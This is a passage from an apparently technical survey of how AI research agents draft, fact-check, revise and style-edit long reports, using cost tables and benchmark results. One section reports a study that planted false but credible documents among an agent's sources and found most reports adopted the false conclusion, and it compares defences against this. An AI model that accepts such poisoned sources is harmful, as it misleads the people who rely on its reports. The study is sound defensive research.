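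Caching removes most of the remaining difference. Only 68,000 of the 728,000 tokens are new. These are the summaries in the first call and one more section in each later call. The other 660,000 repeat text the model has already processed. The table uses Claude Fable 5.2's prices, at which cached input costs a fortieth as much as new input, and assumes no extra charge for storing text in the cache.

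| Cost | One writing call | 12 calls, no caching | 12 calls, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading while drafting | $0.43 | $5.82 | $0.68 |
| Writing the report | $0.64 | $0.64 | $0.64 |
| Making the summaries | $10.67 | $10.67 | $10.67 |
| Total | $11.73 | $17.13 | $11.98 |

The 12 calls make the report 46% more expensive without caching, but add only about 25 cents, or 2%, with it. To get this saving, the developer has to start every call with the summaries, followed by the finished sections, in the same order each time, and put the instructions for the new section last. If the instructions come first, each call begins differently and the model has to process all the summaries again at full price.

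## Does a separate fact-checking or revising step make the document more accurate?

A separate check can make a report more accurate if comparing a claim with its source reveals the error. Revising the report afterwards is riskier. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that research agents made about 90% of the changes simulated users asked for, but damaged about 30% of the points their reports had already covered.

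### How a claim check works

Like claim-level scoring, a checker extracts claims, finds evidence and judges whether it supports each claim, though a checker may also search for new evidence. Unlike scoring, it then keeps, corrects or deletes each claim. Anthropic's citation agent skips this last step because it can only add citations.

An early version of this step, Chain-of-Verification, came from researchers at Meta in 2023. The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to test the facts in it, answered those questions and revised the draft. The method worked better when the model answered the questions without the draft in its input, so that it couldn't copy mistakes from the draft. But the model had no search tool, so it could only check the draft against what it had learned in training.

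Newer checkers use documents as evidence. In *ScientistOne* (2026), a system for autonomous research, the writer tags each claim with its evidence. The checker drops any claim without a source and applies a different test to each type of claim. It compares numbers with the experiment's log, allowing for rounding and different units. For a citation, a model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim, so a sound claim could fail if its evidence appears only in the body of the paper.

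The checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) require separate verdicts on whether a claim's own citation supports it and whether the evidence as a whole does. Two errors reported in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) show why the distinction matters. One report dated the end of a British investigation into Amazon to February 2024, but the page it cited gives 3 November. Another correctly stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. The first claim needs a new date. A checker that labelled both claims "unsupported" might delete the second, which is true and only needs a new source.

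Deleting claims can also make a document more accurate but less complete. Suppose 12 of a report's 120 cited claims are wrong. A checker flags nine of the wrong claims and six of the 108 correct ones. If it deletes everything it flags, the share of correct claims rises from 90% to 97%, but the report loses six correct claims and still has three wrong ones.

The cost depends on how much evidence the checker reads. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, giving it a full 8,000-word paper for each of the 120 claims would cost about $10. Giving it a 500-token passage for each claim would cost about 50 cents in total, but the passage might omit an important caveat.

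### Errors that a claim check misses

*DealsFlow* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on startups for venture-capital investors. Two reviewers checked all 240 cited claims in 20 reports. The sources fully supported 84% of the claims, but 14 of the reports needed at least one correction.

| Correction | Number |
|---|---|
| Qualifying an overstated or partly supported claim | 12 |
| Removing or replacing an unsupported claim | 8 |
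| Adding an important issue that the report left out | 6 |
| Repairing a citation | 3 |

An automatic claim check could in principle find 23 of these 29 problems. It would miss the six omissions because there is no claim to extract. To find them, a checker needs something to compare the report with, such as a checklist or notes on the sources.

A report can also stray from the request without making any false claims. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 100 runs of each of two research systems for three kinds of error. Open Deep Research drifted from the request in 51 runs and made up claims to fill gaps in 25. Step Deep Research drifted in 7 and made up claims in 80, so a claim check would suit it much better. They recommend separate verification and repair stages but did not test them.

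Contradictions between distant sections are also easy to miss. In the earlier battery example, a checker that takes one claim at a time would accept both definitions of a worn-out battery. A person or a later model call has to compare the two sections to catch the conflict.

Checking a claim against its source won't catch an error in the source. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false but credible documents among the sources for 100 research tasks. None of the reports reached the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% did after a single one was added. With the default setting of three documents, the rate was 40.5% when they were added before the research began and 85.5% when they were added just before the final writing.

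Zhu and colleagues then tested two defences on the DeerFlow system, with three models. One was an instruction, given before the research, to verify important claims with independent sources. The other was a second agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and revised the report accordingly.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
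| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Claim check after the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The claim check helped, but how much depended on the model. With Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three, using both defences gave the 62% result, which was worse than using either alone. The checker searched the same collection as the original agent, so it could find the false documents again and accept them. A checker that read only the report's citations would have been even less likely to notice the problem.

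### What happens when an agent revises its report

Chen and colleagues tested five research agents on 266 questions, each with an expert checklist of what a good report should contain. After an agent wrote its report, Chen and colleagues drew at random a checklist item that the report didn't fully cover. A model then turned the item into a natural request, such as a request to explain a gene's effect on other pathways. The agent then returned a revised report. The break rate measures the damage to what was already there:

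break rate = covered items whose score fell / all items covered before the revision

An item counts as covered if the first report dealt with it at least partly. The table shows the results for requests about content. The last two columns give changes in percentage points, averaged over the study's three sets of questions.

| Agent | Request fulfilled | Break rate | Coverage | Citation accuracy |
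|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6% | 29.7% | −5.9 | −14.5 |
| Perplexity | 92.6% | 34.3% | −10.1 | −19.5 |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | −8.5 | −6.9 |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | −5.0 | Not scored |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | +0.3 | −4.8 |

Suppose a checklist has 25 items and the first report covers 16. A revision that fulfills one request adds one item, but at a break rate of 31% it also damages about five of the original 16. Some of those five may only go from fully to partly covered, and the revision may also cover other new items. This is why coverage fell by much less than the break rate suggests.

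Requests about format should not affect the content, but they had an average break rate of 21%. In one example, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the company Palantir, and the revision left out a paragraph. OpenAI's agent also lost 9 to 20 percentage points of citation accuracy after format requests, depending on the set of questions.

Chen and colleagues also let the agents revise up to three times on 75 of the questions. Perplexity's agent fulfilled about 90% of the requests in each round, but only 66% of all the requests were still fulfilled in the final version. It had undone some earlier corrections, even though the requests for them were still in its input. Making several requests at once led to larger gains in coverage and lower break rates, so it seems better to collect corrections and make them in one round.

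Random changes in the judge's scores probably raise the break rate somewhat, because it counts only losses. Two authors reviewed 30 apparent losses and agreed with about 96% of the judge's scores, though they could see those scores as they decided. Coverage is a safer measure because it counts gains as well as losses, and it still fell for four of the five agents.

The agents ran on models from 2025, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and newer ones may revise more carefully. The stronger o3 still had a break rate of 19% on ten questions. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) found a similar pattern with three models on 50 tasks. Reports improved after one round of feedback on the research strategy, but later revisions dropped points that earlier versions had covered. According to the study, this happened because the agents rewrote the full report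 each time.

### Changing only the passage that is wrong

A model that rewrites a whole report to correct one sentence also has to reproduce every other sentence. If each of 200 facts has a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite, an average of two are lost after one rewrite and about six after three. If the model returns only the corrected passage, software can keep the rest of the report unchanged.

The damage has also become harder to spot. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured how repeated edits damage documents. Deleted text accounted for 70–73% of the damage with GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer models mostly altered the content instead. Checking the length of each section would have caught the placeholders that GPT-5.2 left in *DeepSynth-Eval*, but would miss a changed figure. Comparing the old and new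 text word by word would find both.

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to improve their agents' revisions. The first turned the user's request into a detailed edit plan, with an instruction to leave the rest of the document alone. The second gave the revision to a separate model, Qwen3-30B, with a search tool. The table shows the results for OpenAI's agent on requests about content.

| Method | Break rate | Coverage | Citation accuracy |
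|---|---|---|---|
| Normal revision | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| With an edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| By a separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |

Both remedies preserved more of the content and increased coverage instead of reducing it, but the citations got even worse. The reviser may have handled the citations badly because it had not done the original research. Both remedies still rewrote the whole report, so they don't show what happens when the model can change only one passage.

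*PatchWrite* (2026) tested revision on 192 editing jobs, using very short articles with planted faults. When the experimenters supplied the correct fix, one-line patches scored 1.00 for preserving existing material and rewritten sections scored 0.00. When a model wrote the patches, 84.9% of those the system accepted passed a strict check that the fault was gone.

*MemMend* (2026) compared local patches with whole-answer rewriting on 886 questions with short answers, and patches had only a small advantage. They scored 0.8 points higher out of 100 on word overlap with the correct answer, and a model judge's verdicts showed no clear difference. Patches may help more in a long report, which has more correct text that a full rewrite could damage, but neither study tested one.

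Local editing can also leave other passages out of date if they depend on the one that changes. *LEDGER* (2026) gives the example of a paper in which a theorem's error bound changes from one that grows with the size of the problem to a constant. Correcting only the theorem would leave six references elsewhere out of date. LEDGER records which passages depend on each other, so the model can update them all after reading about 12% of the document.

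Sometimes too much has changed for local repairs to be enough. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) tested ways to update news-style summaries as events developed. Local repair improved the old summaries, especially when a figure or a status had changed, but writing a new summary worked best overall because later evidence often changed the whole account. In a long report, a wrong date needs only a local repair, but a section may need to be rewritten if a study that supports the main conclusion is retracted.

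An editor can still make a report worse when it has the sources. Meituan gave an editor up to 24,000 characters of source excerpts and let it make up to three passes over each report. The edits corrected a fact in one report and made the attribution of claims worse in another.

### An audit of aligned translations

In a September 2026 experiment, adding an auditor greatly improved results on long documents. *When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) tested ways to match segments of Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan texts with existing English translations. The system receives the original in segments and the English as one continuous text, and must return the exact English words for each segment. Human editors had already matched these texts, so software could score the answers.

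Three of the methods used the same model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The first called the model directly. The second was an agent that could run code and check the format of its output. The third added an auditor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reviewed the agent's answer in a fresh session without access to the human matches. In each of up to five reviews, the auditor either approved the answer or asked for specific changes, which the agent then made. The table shows the share of segments that each method matched the same way the human editors did.

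| Texts | Segments | Direct call | Agent | Agent and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 452 short passages | 9,833 | 93.4% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| 10 whole Pāli discourses | 1,486 | 71.5% | 84.3% | 92.1% |
| The same discourses in pieces of about 850 words | 1,486 | 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

In the complete discourses, the audit corrected 116 segments and damaged none, with all the gains in the three longest. In one of these, the agent had shifted the English for 63 consecutive segments by one place, which the auditor could see by reading the two texts side by side. On the short passages, the auditor approved 437 of the 452 answers at the first review. Its changes corrected 16 segments and damaged 13, and the audit roughly tripled the estimated cost, from $2.03 to $6.02.

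Splitting the discourses into pieces worked as well as the audit, even with a direct call. But Metzger used the human matches to find the right English for each piece, so splitting would probably score lower without them.

The experiment also shows why software should copy the text. The direct call changed the English in 14 of the 452 short texts, despite instructions to copy it exactly. For example, it corrected some misspelled names and skipped a 12-word phrase in a list. The agent avoided this in nearly every case by using code to extract the English.

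Alignment is much easier to check than open-ended prose because an auditor can compare each segment with its matching passage without knowing what the rest of the document should say. Checking a quotation or a figure against a cited page is similar, so a report with many quotations and figures could benefit in the same way. But an auditor can't look up in a source passage whether a report gives too much weight to one study or draws a fair conclusion from several. The large gain on the discourses is therefore good evidence that an auditor would help with citations and copied facts, but only weak evidence that it would improve a report's argument.

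### Does the checker need to be a separate agent?

Metzger's auditor had a fresh context, ran on a different model and used extra tokens, so any of these could explain the gain. None of the studies here compares self-review, a fresh context and a different model on the same drafts.

The evidence for self-review is poor. Chen and colleagues also told their agents, "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." Only LangChain's agent gained coverage, by 3.6 points, and citation accuracy fell for all four agents with citation scores. Of the reports revised by Perplexity's agent, 68% had no citations. Metzger cites a survey that found self-correction succeeded when models had reliable outside feedback. When the feedback came only from a prompted model, the survey found no success except on unusually suitable tasks.

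A fresh context can help even if the model stays the same. The second agent in Zhu and colleagues' experiment used the same model as the first and reduced the number of false conclusions. When checking was their only task, the three models labelled every planted document as misleading, but they often accepted its conclusion during a long research task. Zhu and colleagues kept only the documents that all the models had labelled as misleading, so this result doesn't show how reliable the models are as checkers.

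*Feedback Machines*, a guide to using AI for feedback on research papers, recommends a fresh session for every review, never the session that wrote the text. It warns that AI reviewers often invent results, so their suggestions need checking too. A different model might find errors that the first one tends to miss, but Metzger's experiment can't confirm this because it didn't have Muse Spark audit its own work from a fresh session.

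Adding reviewers and having them debate seems to help less than one might expect. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) asked researchers who had written 44 meta-analyses in economics to rank three AI reviews of their own papers by how useful they were for improving the paper. One review came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from debate systems that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. All three reviews followed the same template and length, and the researchers did not know how each one had been produced.

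The authors preferred the single pass, by 0.66 rank points over one debate system and 0.57 over the other. If every author ranked all three without ties, the single pass had an average rank of about 1.6 and the debates about 2.2 and 2.3. One of the debate systems used roughly 30 times as many tokens as the single pass. The study measured how useful the authors found the reviews, not how many real errors each review caught. An older paper, *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with correct answers and found that they did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods.

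Havranek and Irsova would have made a different choice if they had relied on a model judge. Gemini, the only judge from a model family that had written none of the reviews, ranked the more expensive debate system first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's human referee report last, while authors who remembered their report usually ranked it first. A developer who used these judges to choose a reviewing process could have paid for the debate system and received less useful feedback.

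## Is style better controlled by one set of instructions or by a separate editor?

"Style" can mean at least three things. The first is following rules simple enough for software to check, such as a word limit for each section or a list of words to avoid. The second is a consistent voice, so that all the sections sound like the work of one author. The third is readability, or how easily people can follow the text. A report can follow every rule and keep a consistent voice but still be hard to read.

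None of the studies here compares a single writer with a separate editor when both are given the same style rules. There is good evidence on how many rules a model can follow at once and some on how rewriting changes meaning, but very little on voice.

### How many rules fit in one instruction?

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested 20 models on a benchmark called IFScale. Each model had to write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Models also tended to favour words that came earlier in the list.

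Newer models do far better. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newest models handled 500 words so easily that Arize had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on a 5,000-word list, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of 2,000. With even longer lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output for thinking and returned little or no report.

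But IFScale only checks whether a word appears somewhere in the text. A model can use a word once, whereas it has to follow a rule about sentence length throughout. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) mixed 36 kinds of rule, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a forbidden word, or sentences that keep getting longer. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 rules at once, and software checked every rule. GPT-5.5 did best, but its chance of meeting all the rules fell below 50% at seven rules. For 12 of the models, the chance fell below 50% at three or fewer.

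Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the chances multiply. If pᵢ is the chance of meeting rule i, then for k rules:

chance of meeting all k rules ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

A model that meets each rule 95% of the time meets 12 rules at once 54% of the time and 30 rules at once only 21% of the time. This also helps explain why GPT-5.5 looks so much better on IFScale, which gives credit for each word separately, so a report that lacks 50 of 5,000 required words still scores 99%.

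As the number of rules grew, models got worse at following structural rules about twice as fast as they did at following rules about words. Planning the text first didn't help. When Vasileva asked GPT-5.5 to check and revise its own text, it fell below 50% at eight rules instead of seven. Software that identified the broken rules might help more than having the model find its own mistakes, but the study did not test this.

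In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models longer lists of rules for writing a short essay. Every list included the same five rules, among them a word range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest were words to use or avoid. The table shows how often each model followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
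| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

No format for the rules, such as a list or a table, worked best for every model. Counting only essays that follow every rule is a strict test. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all 40 rules in 23.8% of its essays. If failures are independent, it followed each rule about 96% of the time, and a typical essay broke one or two. A later step could fix so few errors.

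Long documents are also harder because the model has to keep following the rules as the text grows. In He and colleagues' tests of older models, one task asked for 500 sections, 100 of which had to meet a special requirement, and no model got more than 40 of those 100 right. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, found that models became less accurate as a conversation went on, even with a single rule, and that accuracy fell further when users added several rules along the way. An agent that writes 12 sections in one session may have the same problem, so it seems sensible to repeat the rules before each section.

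Few tests use a real style guide. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had older models write news articles in Associated Press style. But the score combined style with coverage of the required facts, so it can't show how well the models followed the guide.

Splitting the work into stages doesn't always make models follow instructions better. In *DeepSynth-Eval*, GPT-5.2 followed structural instructions less well in a staged process than in a single call.

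### Does the voice drift?

Human writing also changes in style within a text, so any measurement of drift needs a human baseline. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the first and second parts of human texts and found that the shift in style could be statistically significant. When models continued the same texts, some moved far from the original style and others matched it closely. This comparison measures how well a model imitates another writer's style, which is a different task from keeping its own style consistent.

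A model's style seems to vary little between calls. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a model drafted texts from different people's notes, and drafts based on one person's notes were no more alike in style than drafts based on different people's. Twelve parallel calls to the same model may therefore sound fairly similar even without detailed instructions. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also found that models' writing changed less over time than people's in meaning and emotional tone, but more in vocabulary.

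An editor may not reliably supply a voice other than the model's default. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports a consistent statistical style in text that models write, but not in text they edit. An editor can also remove an existing voice. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that revising personal narratives with a model systematically changes their contractions, pronouns, punctuation and variety of words.

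These findings are only indirect evidence, because none of the studies tracks a model's voice across a long report or compares the voice of parallel and sequential drafts.

### What a style edit does to the meaning

An editor that sees only the draft can't tell which awkward phrases are there for a reason. It might change "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent" because that sounds stronger, even though the source may not support that precision.

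*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether model judges notice such changes. Each of 80 passages had one altered qualifier, for example "all streams" instead of "some streams". In one version, that was the only change. In another, Gemma 4 31B reworded the rest of the passage but copied the altered sentence exactly. The judges assessed this second version both with and without a short checklist of details to check, such as certainty, frequency and scope. They should have rejected every altered passage. The table shows how often they approved one.

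| Judge | One change only | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

A judge that caught the change in the original passage often missed it when the surrounding words were different. DeepSeek described one change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage. The checklist helped a lot, but Kaliutau did not test it on full rewrites that preserved the meaning, so it may also reject good edits.

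Because the errors were planted, these figures don't measure how often an editor introduces them. But a review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible further change in meaning in 20, even though Gemma had been told to keep every fact and qualification. Annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) agreed that such changes were uncommon when models polished scientific claims, though they disagreed about which claims had changed. The amount of rewriting may explain the difference, since Gemma had to reword every sentence except one, while some of the polishing requests only asked for corrected grammar.

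An editor can also make claims too weak. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models revised 77 paragraphs from computer science papers without seeing the rest of each paper. They softened 3–11% of the claims when asked only to polish the text, and 14–33% under most requests that mentioned peer review. When asked for scientific accuracy, they also added qualifications that the paragraph gave no reason for.

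GPT-6 Astra made the largest changes and sometimes withdrew a claim entirely. Two PhD students checked 48 of its changes against the full papers, and both considered 28 justified and 10 unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Both students judged 36 of 60 qualifications from three models redundant.

Liao and colleagues then asked four other PhD students to rate two sets of rewrites by GPT-6 Astra. For one set, the model was asked to polish the text, and for the other, to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

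| Readers' rating | Polished | Revised for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

Two AI reviewers preferred the versions that people found harder to read, scoring them 1.2 points higher out of 10 on average. With only four human readers, the result is not conclusive, but it is a reason to distrust readability scores from AI reviewers.

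It seems safest to ask a style editor only to polish. After three rounds of polishing, GPT-6 Astra had withdrawn just 0.2% of the authors' claims, but when it reviewed and revised the same paragraphs, it withdrew 25% in the first round. Some claims do need to be weaker, but deciding which ones requires the evidence, so this belongs in a fact-checking step.

### A global editor and local editors

LongCat-DeepResearch, which Meituan described in September 2026, separates decisions about the whole report from the rewriting of each section. It works in five steps:

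1. Three planners each search the web briefly and propose a plan. A judge combines the plans, a critic looks for gaps, and a reviser fills them. The result, called the ResearchSpec, gives each section a scope, research questions, required examples and possible sources.
2. A separate researcher for each section receives the whole ResearchSpec, gathers more evidence and writes the section with citations. The researchers work in parallel.
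3. Software joins the sections without changing them.
4. A global editor reads the full draft and issues directives, such as which section should keep a repeated explanation.
5. Local editors also receive the full draft, but each rewrites only its assigned section.

In a report on managing investments, two sections covered the same 1992 findings by the economists Fama and French. The global editor assigned the details to the later section and asked for a reference to it in the earlier one. The local editor shortened the earlier passage and added "discussed in detail in S1.5". This removed the repetition, but the reference was broken because the heading in the finished report didn't include the label S1.5. The edit also dropped the qualification "when used alone" from the draft's statement that beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, did not explain average returns.

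For a 16,000-token report in 12 sections, one global and 12 local editors that each read the whole draft would read 208,000 tokens in total. This would cost about $1.66 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price without caching.

Meituan compared the system with three commercial products on three public benchmarks and one of its own. The table shows each overall score beside the score on the measure closest to style. Model judges gave all the scores.

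| Measure | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench: overall | 50.21 | 54.95 | 53.43 | 55.25 |
| Readability | 49.28 | 51.51 | 51.35 | 49.96 |
| DeepResearch Bench II: overall | 46.72 | 47.16 | 48.18 | 51.35 |
| Presentation | 84.81 | 86.98 | 81.02 | 83.13 |
| ResearchRubrics: overall | 64.92 | 74.21 | 72.91 | 79.83 |
| Communication | 59.64 | 64.24 | 53.33 | 60.00 |
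| Meituan's benchmark: overall | 42.49 | 76.59 | 61.42 | 76.04 |
| Presentation | 21.35 | 74.64 | 53.20 | 52.99 |

LongCat had the highest overall score on all three public benchmarks, but ChatGPT scored higher on every measure of style. Meituan acknowledges that LongCat's reports can be long, dense or repetitive.

The overall scores reflect the combined effects of the workflow and the model, and the model clearly matters. When Meituan kept the workflow but replaced its previous LongCat model with the current one, the ResearchRubrics score rose from 71.90 to 79.83, a larger gain than the system's lead over ChatGPT.

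An ablation on smaller sets of questions gives a better idea of what each part contributes.

| Version | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.68 | 79.14 |
| Simpler planning | 44.65 | 74.46 |
| One researcher drafts the whole report | 45.64 | 78.49 |
| No editor | 48.60 | 78.00 |

Removing the editor made little difference, while simpler planning lowered both scores by more than four points. But these scores mostly measure content, and Meituan did not complete a readability comparison of these versions. The most useful test for this question would have compared the readability of the single researcher's reports with that of the parallel drafts.

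### What more editing did to readability

Meituan did measure readability in a separate test of the editor. GPT-5.5 compared each edited report with its unedited draft, in both orders. If m is its average preference for the edited version, from −2 to 2, then:

readability score = 50 + 25m

A score of 50 means no preference. The original editor made one pass. An enhanced editor made up to three passes and also had source excerpts and fact-checking instructions.

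| Version | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 55.87 | 85.91 | – |
| Original editor, one round | 56.04 | 85.66 | 50.00 |
| Enhanced editor, one round | 55.15 | 85.18 | 50.42 |
| Enhanced editor, two rounds | 55.68 | 86.87 | 53.33 |
| Enhanced editor, three rounds | 58.38 | 86.00 | 53.96 |

Average readability rose with each enhanced round, but the trend differed between the two benchmarks. After three rounds, m was +0.500 on ResearchRubrics and −0.183 on DeepResearch Bench II, which the formula converts to scores of 62.5 and 45.4. GPT-5.5 therefore rated the edited reports above the unedited drafts on ResearchRubrics and below them on DeepResearch Bench II.

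Benchmark scores rose more where readability got worse. Three rounds of editing raised the score by 2.5 points on DeepResearch Bench II, where readability declined, but by only 0.1 on ResearchRubrics, where readability improved. Perhaps the editor made some reports more complete but less clear, but the judge was also inconsistent. In one report, it gave credit only after editing for facts that were mostly in the draft already.

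The test can't show whether the extra rounds, the sources or the new instructions caused the changes. Meituan also enlarged the question sets after looking at the first results, and no humans rated the reports. *FS-Researcher*'s higher readability rating for writing section by section also came from a model judge.

### Defining a term once

Suppose one rule in the style guide for the report on electric-car batteries is to define each technical term once, where it first appears. Sections 2, 5 and 9 all use "energy density", the energy a battery stores per litre. Section 9 gives figures for whole battery packs, which are lower than those for single cells because a pack also contains casing and cooling. The table shows what each process might produce.

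| Process | Section 2 | Section 5 | Section 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One writer | Defines the term | Uses it | Uses it and says the figures are for packs |
| Parallel writers | Defines it | Defines it again | Defines it again, for packs |
| Parallel writers and a careful editor | Defines it | Uses it | Uses it and says the figures are for packs |

A single writer can follow the rule directly, but thousands of words later it may define the term again or switch to "specific energy", which means energy per kilogram.

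Each parallel writer applies the rule to the term's first appearance in its own section. As with "cycle life" in the earlier example, the outline helps only if the planner addresses the problem in advance.

An editor can remove the repeats after the sections are written. But if the global editor just tells the local editors to delete repeated definitions, the one for section 9 may also delete the note that its figures are for whole packs. Readers would then compare figures for a pack with figures for a single cell. A better instruction would be: "Keep the definition in section 2. In section 9, remove the general definition but keep the note that the figures are for whole packs."

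*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) recommends marking some terms and qualifications as fixed before editing begins. In one example, a copy editor wants to alternate "exposure" and "participation" to avoid repetition, but the two words mean different things in the study. In the battery report, "energy density" would be a fixed term and the note about packs would be a required qualification. Software could then check that both are still there after the edit.
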